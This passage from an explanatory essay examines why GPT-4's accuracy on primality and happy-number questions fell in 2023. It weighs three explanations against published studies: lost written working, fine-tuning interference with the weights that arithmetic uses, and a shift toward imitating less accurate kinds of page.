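The direct answers also let us estimate roughly how much of each fall the missing working could explain. On happy numbers, the March snapshot lost 56.6 points when the prompt did not ask for steps, more than the whole fall of 48.4 points between March and June. On primality, it lost 24.4 points, compared with a total fall of 32.9. The other 8.5 points need another cause, such as a stronger tendency to say "composite" when answering directly.

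### Why written steps help

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token because it has a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. A question with more dependent steps gets no extra layers. But once the model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result as input and run through all the layers again.

When checking whether 17077 is a happy number, the model can't square the digits of 148 until it has calculated 148 from 17077. Writing out the working lets it do one easy step at a time. Trial division is less sequential because dividing 17077 by 7 and dividing it by 13 don't depend on each other, although each long division has dependent steps of its own. This may be one reason asking for steps helped the March GPT-4 more on happy numbers than on primes.

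According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), if a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision writes no intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. If the same kind of transformer writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve.

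The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares the written tokens to a memory that the model keeps updating. The model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but if it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve more of the problems that have to be done in sequence. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with no limit on its steps can imitate any computer program.

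These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not predict a real model's score on a five-digit number. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that one such theorem would begin to apply to a 28-layer model only when the number of tokens in the prompt had more than 10³⁴ digits. He treats the theory as motivation for experiments, not as a forecast.

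In his own experiment, Kurtulush gave three chat models 800 word problems from GSM8K. The models could write at most 32 tokens in one condition and 2,048 in the other. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 23.1% of the problems with the short limit and 91.1% with the long one, which left room for written steps. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.8% to 73.6%. He also sorted the problems by how many calculations they required, and the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, follow the theory closely.

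| Calculations required | Problems | Correct without steps | Correct with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row is based on only 14 problems, but the drop from 53.8% to 18.0% is based on hundreds. Memorized answers do not seem to explain the gap, which stayed between about 60 and 65 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems. The experiment cannot show whether the steps help because of their content or because writing more tokens gives the model more computation.

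Written steps added only 0 to 4.6 points on two benchmarks of general knowledge and school science. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions also became much shorter in June 2023, but its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%. These results match the expectation that missing working does the most harm when the answer depends on a chain of calculations.

### Whether the March model really divided

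Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March snapshot had mostly listed divisors without dividing by them. If so, the missing steps would not matter. The eight randomly chosen responses that Chen and colleagues published only partly support this objection. For two of the numbers, 7937 and 19997, the model listed the primes and stopped. For four others, it wrote a quotient for nearly every odd divisor it tried. Its response about 9241 includes 21 quotients, of which 15 are correct to four decimal places, such as 298.0968 for 9241 ÷ 31, and the other six are off by less than 1. The model is unlikely to have produced these numbers without dividing.

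The response about 4323, which gives false remainders for 3 and 11, shows how real calculation can still fail. Chen and colleagues describe the line about dividing by 3 as a calculation mistake, but the quotient is exactly right. The model also gave the correct whole-number part for 15 of the other 16 divisors. It did the divisions but did not use the results. With 9175, by contrast, it found that dividing by 5 gives 1835 and correctly answered "No".

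None of the eight numbers is a composite without small factors. The March snapshot nearly always failed on such composites in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Their objection is therefore strong for these composites, where the written work rarely led to the right answer, but weak for happy numbers, where asking for steps tripled the model's score.

Later research found that GPT-4's working does not always affect its answers. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) cut off a model's working after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and asked for a final answer. On medical and common-sense questions, GPT-4 matched its original answer almost as often after an early cut as after a late one, which suggests that many of its steps had little influence. For GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, the steps mattered more on the GSM8K maths problems than on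 the other questions.

### How training for other goals can remove the working

Fine-tuning can make a model skip its working without changing how well it calculates. Let w be the share of answers in which the model writes out its working, a₁ its accuracy when it does, and a₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is

w × a₁ + (1 − w) × a₀

In Kurtulush's experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 91.1% when it wrote out its working (a₁) and 23.1% when it didn't (a₀). If further training made this model skip its working half the time, its accuracy would fall to about 57%, even with a₁ and a₀ unchanged.

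Fine-tuning for several ordinary goals could lower w. If people who rate answers prefer short ones, reinforcement learning will make short answers more likely. If the examples in supervised fine-tuning contain only an answer in a fixed format, the model learns to begin with the answer. Examples of brief refusals, meant to make a model more cautious, also teach it to stop after a sentence or two. A small change in the first few tokens may be enough, because a model that has already written "No" can no longer reason before answering.

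The June update to GPT-4 shows signs of all three. GPT-4's answers to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added stronger safety training. Its score on a test of giving yes-or-no answers in square brackets, exactly as instructed, fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June snapshot used the brackets but capitalized the word inside them, so this drop reflects a small change of format. However, GPT-4's answers to programming problems grew about 20% longer, so the update did not shorten all its answers.

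Experiments on other models show that fine-tuning can have this effect. Kurtulush cites an early example by Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced GSM8K in 2021. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights to solve GSM8K problems. Its accuracy was 20.6% when the training solutions included the steps and 5.2% when they contained just the final answer.

Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions and common-sense reading questions, using answers without any steps. They also trained them on GSM8K, with its written solutions. All three models then became less accurate on GSM8K when prompted to reason step by step. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more accurate on most of the test sets when they answered directly. This suggests that the training harmed the models' use of written steps more than their knowledge.

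This account fits the small Llama model less well. After training on medical or common-sense questions, the model also did worse on GSM8K when it answered directly, so the damage was not limited to its written steps. Those steps could also become useless. When asked to reason about a patient with eye pain, the fine-tuned model wrote nearly the same sentence about the symptoms in step after step. Counting the steps or measuring the answer's length would not have revealed the repetition.

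### Models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write long working before every answer. Special markers usually separate the working from the answer. These models could still develop the problem that GPT-4 had in 2023, even though users don't have to ask them for steps. They learned to reason at length through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can undo it. They may also lose more accuracy when that happens, because they depend so heavily on the working, as Kreitner and colleagues found when they limited GPT-5's reasoning on long multiplications.

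Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned a reasoning model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of refusals to harmful requests. In one version of the examples, the working before each refusal was always the same short sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In the other, the working was long and varied. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 91.6% to 48.8% with the short examples, but only to 87.4% with the long ones. The developers of s1.1-32B had built it from a chat model that scored 65.2%, so training on the short examples lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it.

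The short examples also made the model much safer, with harmful answers to 0.8% of the test requests, compared with 30.8% after training on the long examples and 60.4% before either. Huang and colleagues did not measure the length of the model's working on the mathematics problems after training, so the role of length is an inference. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests another possible cause. It found that models lost more reasoning accuracy when the safety examples differed more from what the models would have written themselves.

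In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured the working directly. They fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate block of reasoning. They gave the models 256 problems from GSM8K and checked whether each response contained complete, non-empty working. Qwen3-8B produced it in only 60% of its responses. The model solved 80% of the problems overall, but 98% of those where it wrote out its reasoning.

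These figures imply that Qwen3-8B was right about 53% of the time when its working was missing or incomplete. The gap between 98% and 53% may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, since the model could have written out its working mainly for easier problems. Even so, a model that had lost its ability to do arithmetic would probably not score 98% when it wrote out its steps. When Twist and colleagues used the same chemistry answers but changed the training so that it no longer rewarded empty reasoning, Qwen3-8B kept a high rate of complete working. Learning chemistry therefore did not cause the loss of working.

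The four models differed greatly in how likely they were to stop writing out their working. Nemotron-7B still wrote it out on almost all GSM8K problems, although it stopped reasoning entirely on chemistry questions. Llama-R1-8B wrote out complete working on 58% of the GSM8K problems when the training examples had no reasoning markers, but on all of them when the examples contained an empty pair of markers. Qwen3-8B did better without the markers. A formatting choice unrelated to mathematics can therefore affect whether a model still reasons about a mathematics problem.

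How a model learned to reason also matters. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of a model with 9 billion weights on correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy saw 4,480 solutions once each, and the other saw 579 solutions about eight times each. Both solved about 95% of 221 competition problems. Sheikh then briefly trained them on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics, at three times the earlier learning rate. Both copies stopped beginning their answers with reasoning, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer.

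The difference appeared when Sheikh supplied the marker that opens the reasoning. The copy trained once on each solution solved 94.7% of the problems, so it had lost little more than the tendency to start reasoning. The copy trained repeatedly on the same solutions solved only 59.3%. After a different round of training, on puzzles that came with answers but no working, that copy solved 22.5% even with the marker in place. Its typical response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the other copy, because it often stopped after a few lines.

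The length of the working in the original training also seems to matter. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, removed the passages in which a model reconsiders its own solution, which cut the average working from about 11,600 tokens to 300. It concluded from the results that long, self-correcting reasoning was essential to its models' performance.

Reasoning models can therefore also stop writing out their working, at least when they are small and their later training contains no reasoning. All the models in these experiments had 35 billion weights or fewer, and most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. Developers of the largest commercial models can include reasoning examples in every stage of training, and these experiments do not show how often such models stop writing out their working after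 an update.

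## The view that new training disturbs weights that arithmetic also uses

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at arithmetic even when it answers without writing out its steps. The small Llama model that Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned on medical and common-sense questions also did worse on GSM8K when it answered directly. One possible reason is that a model uses some of the same weights for arithmetic and for other tasks, so training that changes them for another purpose can make its arithmetic less accurate.

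James Zou, a co-author of the GPT-4 study, explained this idea to Scientific American by comparing fine-tuning to gene editing. A model's weights correspond to the base pairs of DNA, and fine-tuning introduces mutations. In both cases, a change made for one purpose can have side effects elsewhere. Zou and other researchers wanted to alter models "surgically", without such effects, but in 2023 they still had no good way to do it.

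A gene editor chooses a site to change, whereas ordinary training adjusts every trainable weight a little at each step, and nobody decides which skills those weights serve. Whether arithmetic gets worse depends on how closely these adjustments match those that would improve arithmetic.

### The effect of one training step on another task

Training lowers a penalty for wrong predictions, which researchers call the loss. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on arithmetic and g_new the gradient of the loss on the new task. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η g_new, which lowers the new loss. If the step is small, the loss on arithmetic changes as follows:

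change in arithmetic loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, the step also improves arithmetic, and if it is negative, the step makes arithmetic worse. Most optimizers rescale the step for each weight, in which case the change is approximately the inner product of g_old and the actual movement of the weights.

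A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show both outcomes. Suppose both weights equal 1 and the arithmetic loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 4)². The loss is then 1, and its gradient is (−2, −4). The table shows how one step of size 0.01 on each of three new tasks affects the arithmetic loss.

| Loss on the new task | Its gradient | Inner product | Weights after the step | Predicted change in arithmetic loss | Actual change |
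|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² | (−2, −2) | 12 | 1.02, 1.02 | −0.12 | −0.116 |
| (w₁ − w₂ − 1)² | (−2, 2) | −4 | 1.02, 0.98 | +0.04 | +0.040 |
| (2w₁ − w₂ − 2)² | (−4, 2) | 0 | 1.04, 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

All three new tasks change both weights, but the first improves arithmetic, the second harms it and the third has no effect on it. Training on a new task therefore damages arithmetic only when it moves the shared weights in a direction that increases arithmetic errors. Some methods for limiting forgetting remove the harmful part of each weight update.

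In a large model, two randomly chosen directions in the space of weights are nearly perpendicular. With n weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is 1/4,096, or 0.00024. If training for friendliness moved the weights in a direction unrelated to arithmetic, it would barely affect sums. Substantial interference therefore requires overlap between what the two tasks use.

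The formula also misses harm to a model that has already learned arithmetic as well as it can. The arithmetic gradient is then close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change. Any harm comes from a further term that grows with the square of the distance moved. In the two-weight model, the arithmetic loss is zero at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. Moving the weights by (0.02, −0.02) raises it to 0.0004, but ten such moves raise it to 0.04, a hundred times as much. Gangwar and colleagues made small models calculate better by training them on more arithmetic, so real models have not always learned arithmetic as well as they can.

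Low-rank adaptation limits how new training can disturb arithmetic. It adds a correction, B(Ax), to an adapted weight matrix's output for an input x. At rank 16, A responds to at most 16 independent directions in the input. If the signals for a question about 17077 have no component in any of them, the correction is zero and the matrix's output is unchanged. But ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent A from responding to directions that carry information about numbers.

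### What arithmetic looks like inside a model

The expected overlap depends on whether the model has parts it uses only for arithmetic. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have examined this question for simple sums.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues searched several open models, including the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, for the neurons that determine the answers to short problems such as 226 − 68. These neurons are units in the feed-forward layers, which process the information at each token separately after the attention layers have moved information between tokens. A small fraction of the neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

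Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. One might become active when the result is between 150 and 180, and another when the result has a certain last digit. Each raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule, and many of them together raise the probability of the correct answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" because they found no single procedure that works for every sum. When they switched off the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy fell mainly on the problems to which that rule applied. If fine-tuning disturbed some of these neurons, the model would probably get some sums wrong and still get similar ones right.

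Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a more orderly structure in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They examined how three models with about 6 to 8 billion weights added numbers below 100. The models represented each number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Adding a number corresponds to rotating around each circle. On the circle for 10, each unit takes up 36°, so 7 lies at 252° and 8 at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

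Rotation also shows how an answer can stay correct as a disturbance grows, then suddenly become wrong. If the model picked the nearest digit on this circle, where digits are 36° apart, an error of 10° would change nothing, but an error of 20° would give the next digit. On the circle for 100, where numbers are 3.6° apart, an error of 2° would be enough to change the answer. Real models combine several circles with other signals, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

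Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the same representation also plays a part in subtraction, multiplication and integer division. If fine-tuning distorted it, several operations could get worse together. The circles may also help explain which composites a model easily recognizes. Circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers encode whether a number is even and what its last digit is, but not whether 7 or 113 divides it. The March 2023 GPT-4 seems to have had the same strength and weakness, though nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check how that model represented numbers.

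There is also some evidence that models use some of the same parts for arithmetic and ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the model combined the two results to get 95. The part that handles a 6 and a 9 was also active in text with no written sum, for instance when the model had to predict a journal volume's year from its number.

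Training on text that never mentions addition could therefore still change a part that addition uses. This need not be harmful. For example, training on journal references with correct years would keep that part accurate, because the same adjustment would serve both tasks and the inner product would be positive. The risk is greater when the new examples use the part without rewarding a correct result.

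None of the three studies tested this view. They examined how models do arithmetic, but did not compare the arithmetic parts of a model before and after fine-tuning for a goal such as friendliness or safety. They also dealt mostly with one-line sums on small numbers, a very different task from testing whether 17077 is prime. They make interference plausible, since number signals appear in several operations and some contexts outside mathematics, but they do not show how often it happens or how much it reduces accuracy.

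### Why exact tasks show damage early

A model with slightly disturbed weights can still write a good letter of sympathy, because many words would do at almost every point. A sum has only one right answer, and if it is one step in a longer calculation, a mistake in it can make the final result wrong too.

The errors compound, as they do in long additions. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability r, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability rⁿ. The table compares a word problem that takes four calculations with the 31 divisibility checks for 17077.

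| Reliability per step | All 4 steps right | All 31 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 73.2% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 53.5% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 20.4% |

A fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% would be hard to notice in a test of single divisions, but it lowers the result for 17077 by almost 20 percentage points. The table assumes that errors are independent, so if a model's errors cluster on a few hard divisors, it will get more numbers entirely right than the table suggests.

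Compounding errors also affect primes and composites differently. The model will call the prime 17077 composite if it wrongly finds a zero remainder in even one check. The same mistake on the composite 17063 still leads to the correct answer. The model gets 17063 wrong only if it misses the factor 113 and doesn't wrongly find a zero remainder for any of the other 30 primes. If each check were 98% reliable, the model would get 17077 right 53% of the time and 17063 right about 99% of the time. Damage to a model's division could therefore look as if the model had learned to answer "composite" by default.

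The collapse in GPT-4's score on primes was not a breakdown of accurate trial division. A fall in reliability from 99.92% to 88.7% per check would lower the score on primes from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Chen and colleagues observed. But a model with 99.92% reliability would also have recognized nearly every composite, including those with no small factors, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March snapshot called almost all of those prime. The June snapshot also answered without writing out any divisions.

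Interference could still have changed GPT-4's default answer. The gradient formula applies to the log-odds of "prime" just as it applies to a loss. If a step on another task lowers those log-odds for many numbers at once, the model can switch from "prime" to "composite" without any change in the mix of primes and composites in its training data. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested a related possibility to Scientific American, that OpenAI may have prioritized safety and affected other capabilities in the process. Her suggestion, like Kapoor's conjecture, is a guess.

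### Training on human choices

Experiments in which researchers control the fine-tuning themselves provide direct evidence about side effects. Researchers have trained models to use a warmer tone, for example, but two studies with other goals show the loss of arithmetic more clearly.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 base models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The data consisted of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. Each training text described one participant's whole session, with the instructions, what the person saw and how they responded. The loss counted only the person's responses, often a single letter for the key they had pressed.

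After the training, models with 0.6 to 1 billion weights could predict the choices of new participants as well as an earlier model with 70 billion. Oh and Gobet then ran general benchmarks on eight of the models, five from the Qwen3 family and three from the Llama family. The table shows the changes on GSM8K.

| Model | Change on GSM8K, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
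| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | −25 | yes |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | −15 | yes |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −5 | no |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −17 | yes |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | −12 | yes |
| Llama, 1 billion | −5 | yes |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0 | no |
| Llama, 8 billion | −10 | yes |

GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of the eight models. Scores on a benchmark of formal planning, which also requires several exact steps, also fell significantly in six. Average scores on a group of language and reasoning tests changed by at most 2 points in any model. Five other general tests, including one of multiple-choice questions on school science, showed no significant change in any model, but even losses of 9 points did not count as significant there, so the study could have missed moderate damage to other skills. Many scores on a set of ethics tests changed significantly, some upwards and some downwards.

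Oh and Gobet suggest that capacity explains the pattern, because a larger model has room for both the old skill and the new one, while a smaller model has to trade one for the other. The results only partly fit this explanation. The smallest Qwen3 model lost the most, but the one with 8 billion weights lost more than three times as much as the one with 4 billion. Among the Llama models, the largest lost the most. Small models may also have started with lower scores, so the drop of only 5 points in the Llama model with 1 billion weights could be a large share of its original score.

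In the same study, Oh and Gobet had most of what they needed for a stricter test of interference. They varied the rank of the low-rank correction from 4 to 64 but reported the general benchmarks only for rank 16. A larger drop in GSM8K scores at higher ranks would have supported the idea that disturbing the weights more does more harm. They also did not measure GSM8K after training on the same amount of unrelated text with equally short answers, which would have shown whether the psychological content mattered.

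### Training for calibrated randomness

Language models are bad at choosing randomly. Qwen3-14B output Wednesday 80% of the time when prompted for a random day of the week. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights.

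Each of the 1,988 training prompts asked for one random number from a named probability distribution and told the model to write only the number. The prompts covered 24 kinds of distribution. In the "soft" version of the training, the model learned the correct probability of every possible next token. In the "hard" version, it learned from individual numbers drawn at random from the distribution, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Both versions made the models much better at sampling, including when the requests were in plain language. The weekday that Qwen3-14B named most often fell to about 40% of its answers.

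Arithmetic declined most clearly. The table shows scores averaged over the 12 models. Each score is an estimate of performance on a full benchmark, based on 100 of its questions.

| Test | Before | After soft training | After hard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict marking | 49.4 | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| GSM8K, flexible marking | 64.5 | 52.9 | 55.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
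| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 49.8 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 58.7 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

Strict marking accepts an answer only in a set format, while flexible marking accepts the number anywhere near the end. After soft training, the strict score fell by 17.3 points and the flexible score by 11.6. About a third of the strict loss may therefore come from changes in format. The remaining loss is still large, whereas scores on the other tests stayed level or improved.

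The effect of soft training varied between models. On a combined score for all the tests, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 46.3 to 33.2, while Qwen3-14B rose from 68.2 to 71.9. Qwen3-14B may still have lost some arithmetic ability, since the combined score includes GSM8K and gains on other tests could have hidden a loss there.

Baldelli and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from websites, newspapers and other sources. After soft training, 11 of the 12 models did this as well as before or better, including GPT-OSS-20B, whose combined score had fallen a lot. This fits the idea that exact, multi-step tasks are especially sensitive to disturbance, because an average over millions of ordinary words can improve while a few crucial calculations get worse. It also suggests that the training did not simply make all the models' predictions more random. They used greedy decoding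 for GSM8K, so spreading probability more evenly would not have changed an answer as long as the same token remained the most likely.

The amount of training does not explain the differences. Hard training took 1,988 steps and soft training took 189, yet soft training lowered GSM8K scores more. This is consistent with the gradient formula, in which the direction of the steps matters as well as their number. But the two versions differed in several settings, and Baldelli and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to the kind of target alone.

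The goal was also closer to mathematics than friendliness or predicting human choices is. Every prompt asked for a number, and many different numbers were acceptable. A model that learns to vary its answer whenever it is asked for a number has learned nearly the opposite of what arithmetic requires. That conflict would be unusually direct, so training for tone or safety may not cause a loss of the same size.

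### Whether a lower score shows that the skill was overwritten

The main objection to the interference view is that a lower GSM8K score does not show that a model's arithmetic has changed. Both studies trained models to give a short answer at once, without written working. Baldelli and colleagues also turned off reasoning in the models that normally use it. They suggest that this may have pushed the models towards shorter answers in general and so hurt tasks that need reasoning. If so, the scores would have fallen because the models skipped the working, and the weights used for arithmetic might still work as well as before.

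The pattern across tests would fit the models having stopped writing out their working about as well as it fits interference. GSM8K normally requires several written steps, whereas HellaSwag and WinoGrande only require a choice between given options, so a model that stopped writing out its working would lose points on GSM8K but not on the other two. In Oh and Gobet's study, the smallest Qwen3 model also lost 11 points on CoQA, a test of conversational reading that requires written answers but little arithmetic. The simplest check would have been the length of the models' GSM8K answers, which neither study reports.

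Oh and Gobet's results on ethics suggest that a test score can change greatly without a similar change in the ability being tested. After training to predict key presses, the smallest Qwen3 model gained 56 points on a test that asks whether a character trait fits a described person. That training is unlikely to have taught the model so much about virtue. The trait fits in only about one case in five, so a model that always answers "no" scores about 80% and one that always answers "yes" scores about 20%. Switching from always "yes" to always "no" would raise the score by about 60 points. Oh and Gobet do not interpret the result, and a changed default is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. A fall of 25 points on GSM8K might likewise not reflect a loss of arithmetic ability.

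In the calibration study, Baldelli and colleagues adapted only the attention layers. This did not overwrite the weights in the feed-forward layers, where Nikankin and colleagues found their arithmetic neurons. The training could still have changed the signals that reached those neurons, in which case the rules for arithmetic would have survived in the weights but received distorted inputs. Oh and Gobet adapted both kinds of layer, so in their models the neurons themselves could have changed.

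Bare sums would separate these possibilities better than word problems. If a model answered 226 − 68 correctly in a single token before fine-tuning and failed under the same prompt afterwards, the cause could not be a lack of written working. Researchers could then look for the arithmetic neurons in both versions and measure whether the gradients from the new training had opposed those for arithmetic. These results would still not prove that the model had lost the skill, because a different prompt or a little practice might restore it. Lobo and colleagues came closest to such a test when they found that a small Llama model got worse at answering GSM8K problems directly. But GSM8K also measures reading and planning, so it is unclear whether the training damaged those abilities or arithmetic.

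## The view that the model comes to imitate a different kind of page

A fine-tuned model could get more sums wrong even if the weights it uses for arithmetic still worked as before. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text of every kind, including text that contains mistakes. If fine-tuning for a friendly tone makes the model imitate casual forum posts, the model may also reproduce the mistakes in them.

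### Kinds of page and their accuracy

Pre-training text comes from many kinds of page, such as textbooks, news reports and chat logs. They differ in tone and may also differ in how often their arithmetic is correct. A model has to learn both differences to predict the next token well. After "23 × 17 =", the best prediction in a textbook gives nearly all the probability to 391, while in a thread of careless guesses it also gives some probability to wrong answers.

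Pre-training text is usually not labelled by kind, so the model has to infer the kind of page from the vocabulary, punctuation and layout of the text so far. Fine-tuning on friendly replies makes friendly text more probable in general. If the model has learned that friendliness and careless arithmetic occur on the same kind of page, the fine-tuning will make both more likely.

The idea can be written as a formula. Let q be the question and any text before it, a an answer, and k a kind of page. Then

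P(a | q) = Σₖ P(k | q) × P(a | k, q)

The probability of an answer is a sum over the kinds of page. Each term is the probability that the model is continuing that kind of page times the probability of the answer on such a page.

Suppose there are only two kinds of page, and that textbook pages give the right answer 95% of the time and chatty pages 60%. With weights of 0.8 for textbook pages and 0.2 for chatty pages, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%. If fine-tuning changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the probability falls to 70.5%, although the model's predictions for each kind of page have not changed.

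The loss of 17.5 points is the change in weight (0.5) times the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of page (35 points). If both kinds were equally accurate, a change of tone would not affect the model's accuracy. If friendly pages were more accurate than the rest, as they might be when patient teachers write them, training for friendliness would improve the model's arithmetic.

The weights also depend on the prompt. In the example, fine-tuning lowers the odds of a textbook page against a chatty one from 4:1 to 3:7. If a question's formal wording is 20 times as likely in a textbook as on a chatty page, that wording multiplies both odds by 20, which gives textbook weights of about 0.99 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Accuracy then falls only from 94.6% to 91.3%. A model that does worse at arithmetic because it imitates chatty pages should therefore lose much less accuracy on questions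 worded like a textbook.

The figures of 88% and 70.5% assume that the software picks each answer at random according to its probability. If every question had the probabilities in the example, accuracy under greedy decoding would not change, because the right answer would still be the most likely one. Accuracy would fall only on questions where chatty pages favour one wrong answer. For example, if chatty pages gave the right answer to a yes/no question only 20% of the time, the model would switch to the wrong answer once the textbook weight fell below 0.4.

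The term P(a | k, q) is the model's own prediction of the answer on a given kind of page, so its accuracy is limited by the model's ability. A model that can't divide can't match a textbook's accuracy on whether 17077 is prime, even if it assigns a high probability to the page being a textbook. Imitating casual writers should therefore reduce accuracy most on sums that the model can do well and those writers often get wrong.

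### How this differs from a changed mix of answers

Kapoor conjectured that GPT-4's new fine-tuning data contained fewer primes and more composites. This explanation also concerns the text a model has learned to predict, but it requires the fine-tuning data to include questions about primes. A shift towards chatty pages could cause wrong answers even if that data contained no numbers, because the wrong answers would come from pre-training.

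The two ideas predict different test results. A change in how often the model answers "prime" or "composite" would lower its score on one kind of number and raise it on the other, but would not affect a subtraction such as 226 − 68. A shift towards imitating less accurate pages should reduce accuracy on many kinds of calculation at once, by an amount that varies with the tone of the prompt.

GPT-4's primality answers in 2023 look more like a change in the mix of "Yes" and "No" answers, since the June snapshot got more composites right and more primes wrong. The page explanation can account for this only if the pages the model now imitates usually give "No" as the answer when someone asks whether a number is prime. The scores would then result from the model answering "No" by default, and the change of page would explain only where that default came from.

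### Arithmetic by reliable and unreliable authors

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test of this view. It proposes that models group the people who wrote their training text into "personas", clusters of authors who share features such as a formal style and a tendency to be right. If so, a model infers the persona from the context and writes what an author in that cluster would write. It can do this only if truthful authors have recognizable features in common.

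To test the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial arithmetic data. Each line of training text named an author and gave an equation. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. Truthful authors used the true meaning in 80% to 100% of their equations, and untruthful authors used it in 0% to 20%. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful author would usually write 5 as the result for 3 and 2, and an untruthful author 1.

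The main experiment had seven authors and four operators. The model saw three authors use all four operators and the other four authors use only three each. The researchers then asked how the model would complete an equation by one of those four authors with the operator it had never seen that author use.

When the training data contained a clear group of truthful authors, the model predicted that the author who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth, and that the untruthful author would be wrong on it. This pattern did not hold in a version where each fully observed author was right about two operators and wrong about the other two. There, the model even predicted that the most truthful of the partly observed authors would be wrong.

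This shows that a model can learn accuracy as a trait of a group of authors and extend it to calculations it has not seen them do. The page explanation relies on the same ability.

Joshi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the true and the false result from the model's internal signals just before it wrote its answer. For the untruthful author, the probes recovered the true result 92.7% of the time and the false one 96.4%. For the truthful author, the figures were 100% and 79.3%. Control probes for an unrelated operation succeeded only 24% to 48% of the time. The small model seems to have computed both results and then selected the one that matched the author, so changing its answer would require changing only that selection.

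The artificial world makes the task easier than it is in real text. Each line names its author, whereas a language model has to recognize a kind of writer from style. The false answers also follow a rule, such as subtracting instead of adding, and are as easy to compute as the true ones. Real mistakes in sums are often slips that follow no rule. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that real text lacks such author labels and that their true and false answers are equally easy to compute. They also did not fine-tune these small models for a tone, so the experiment covers how a model learns the link between authors and accuracy, but not the step in which a change of tone activates that link.

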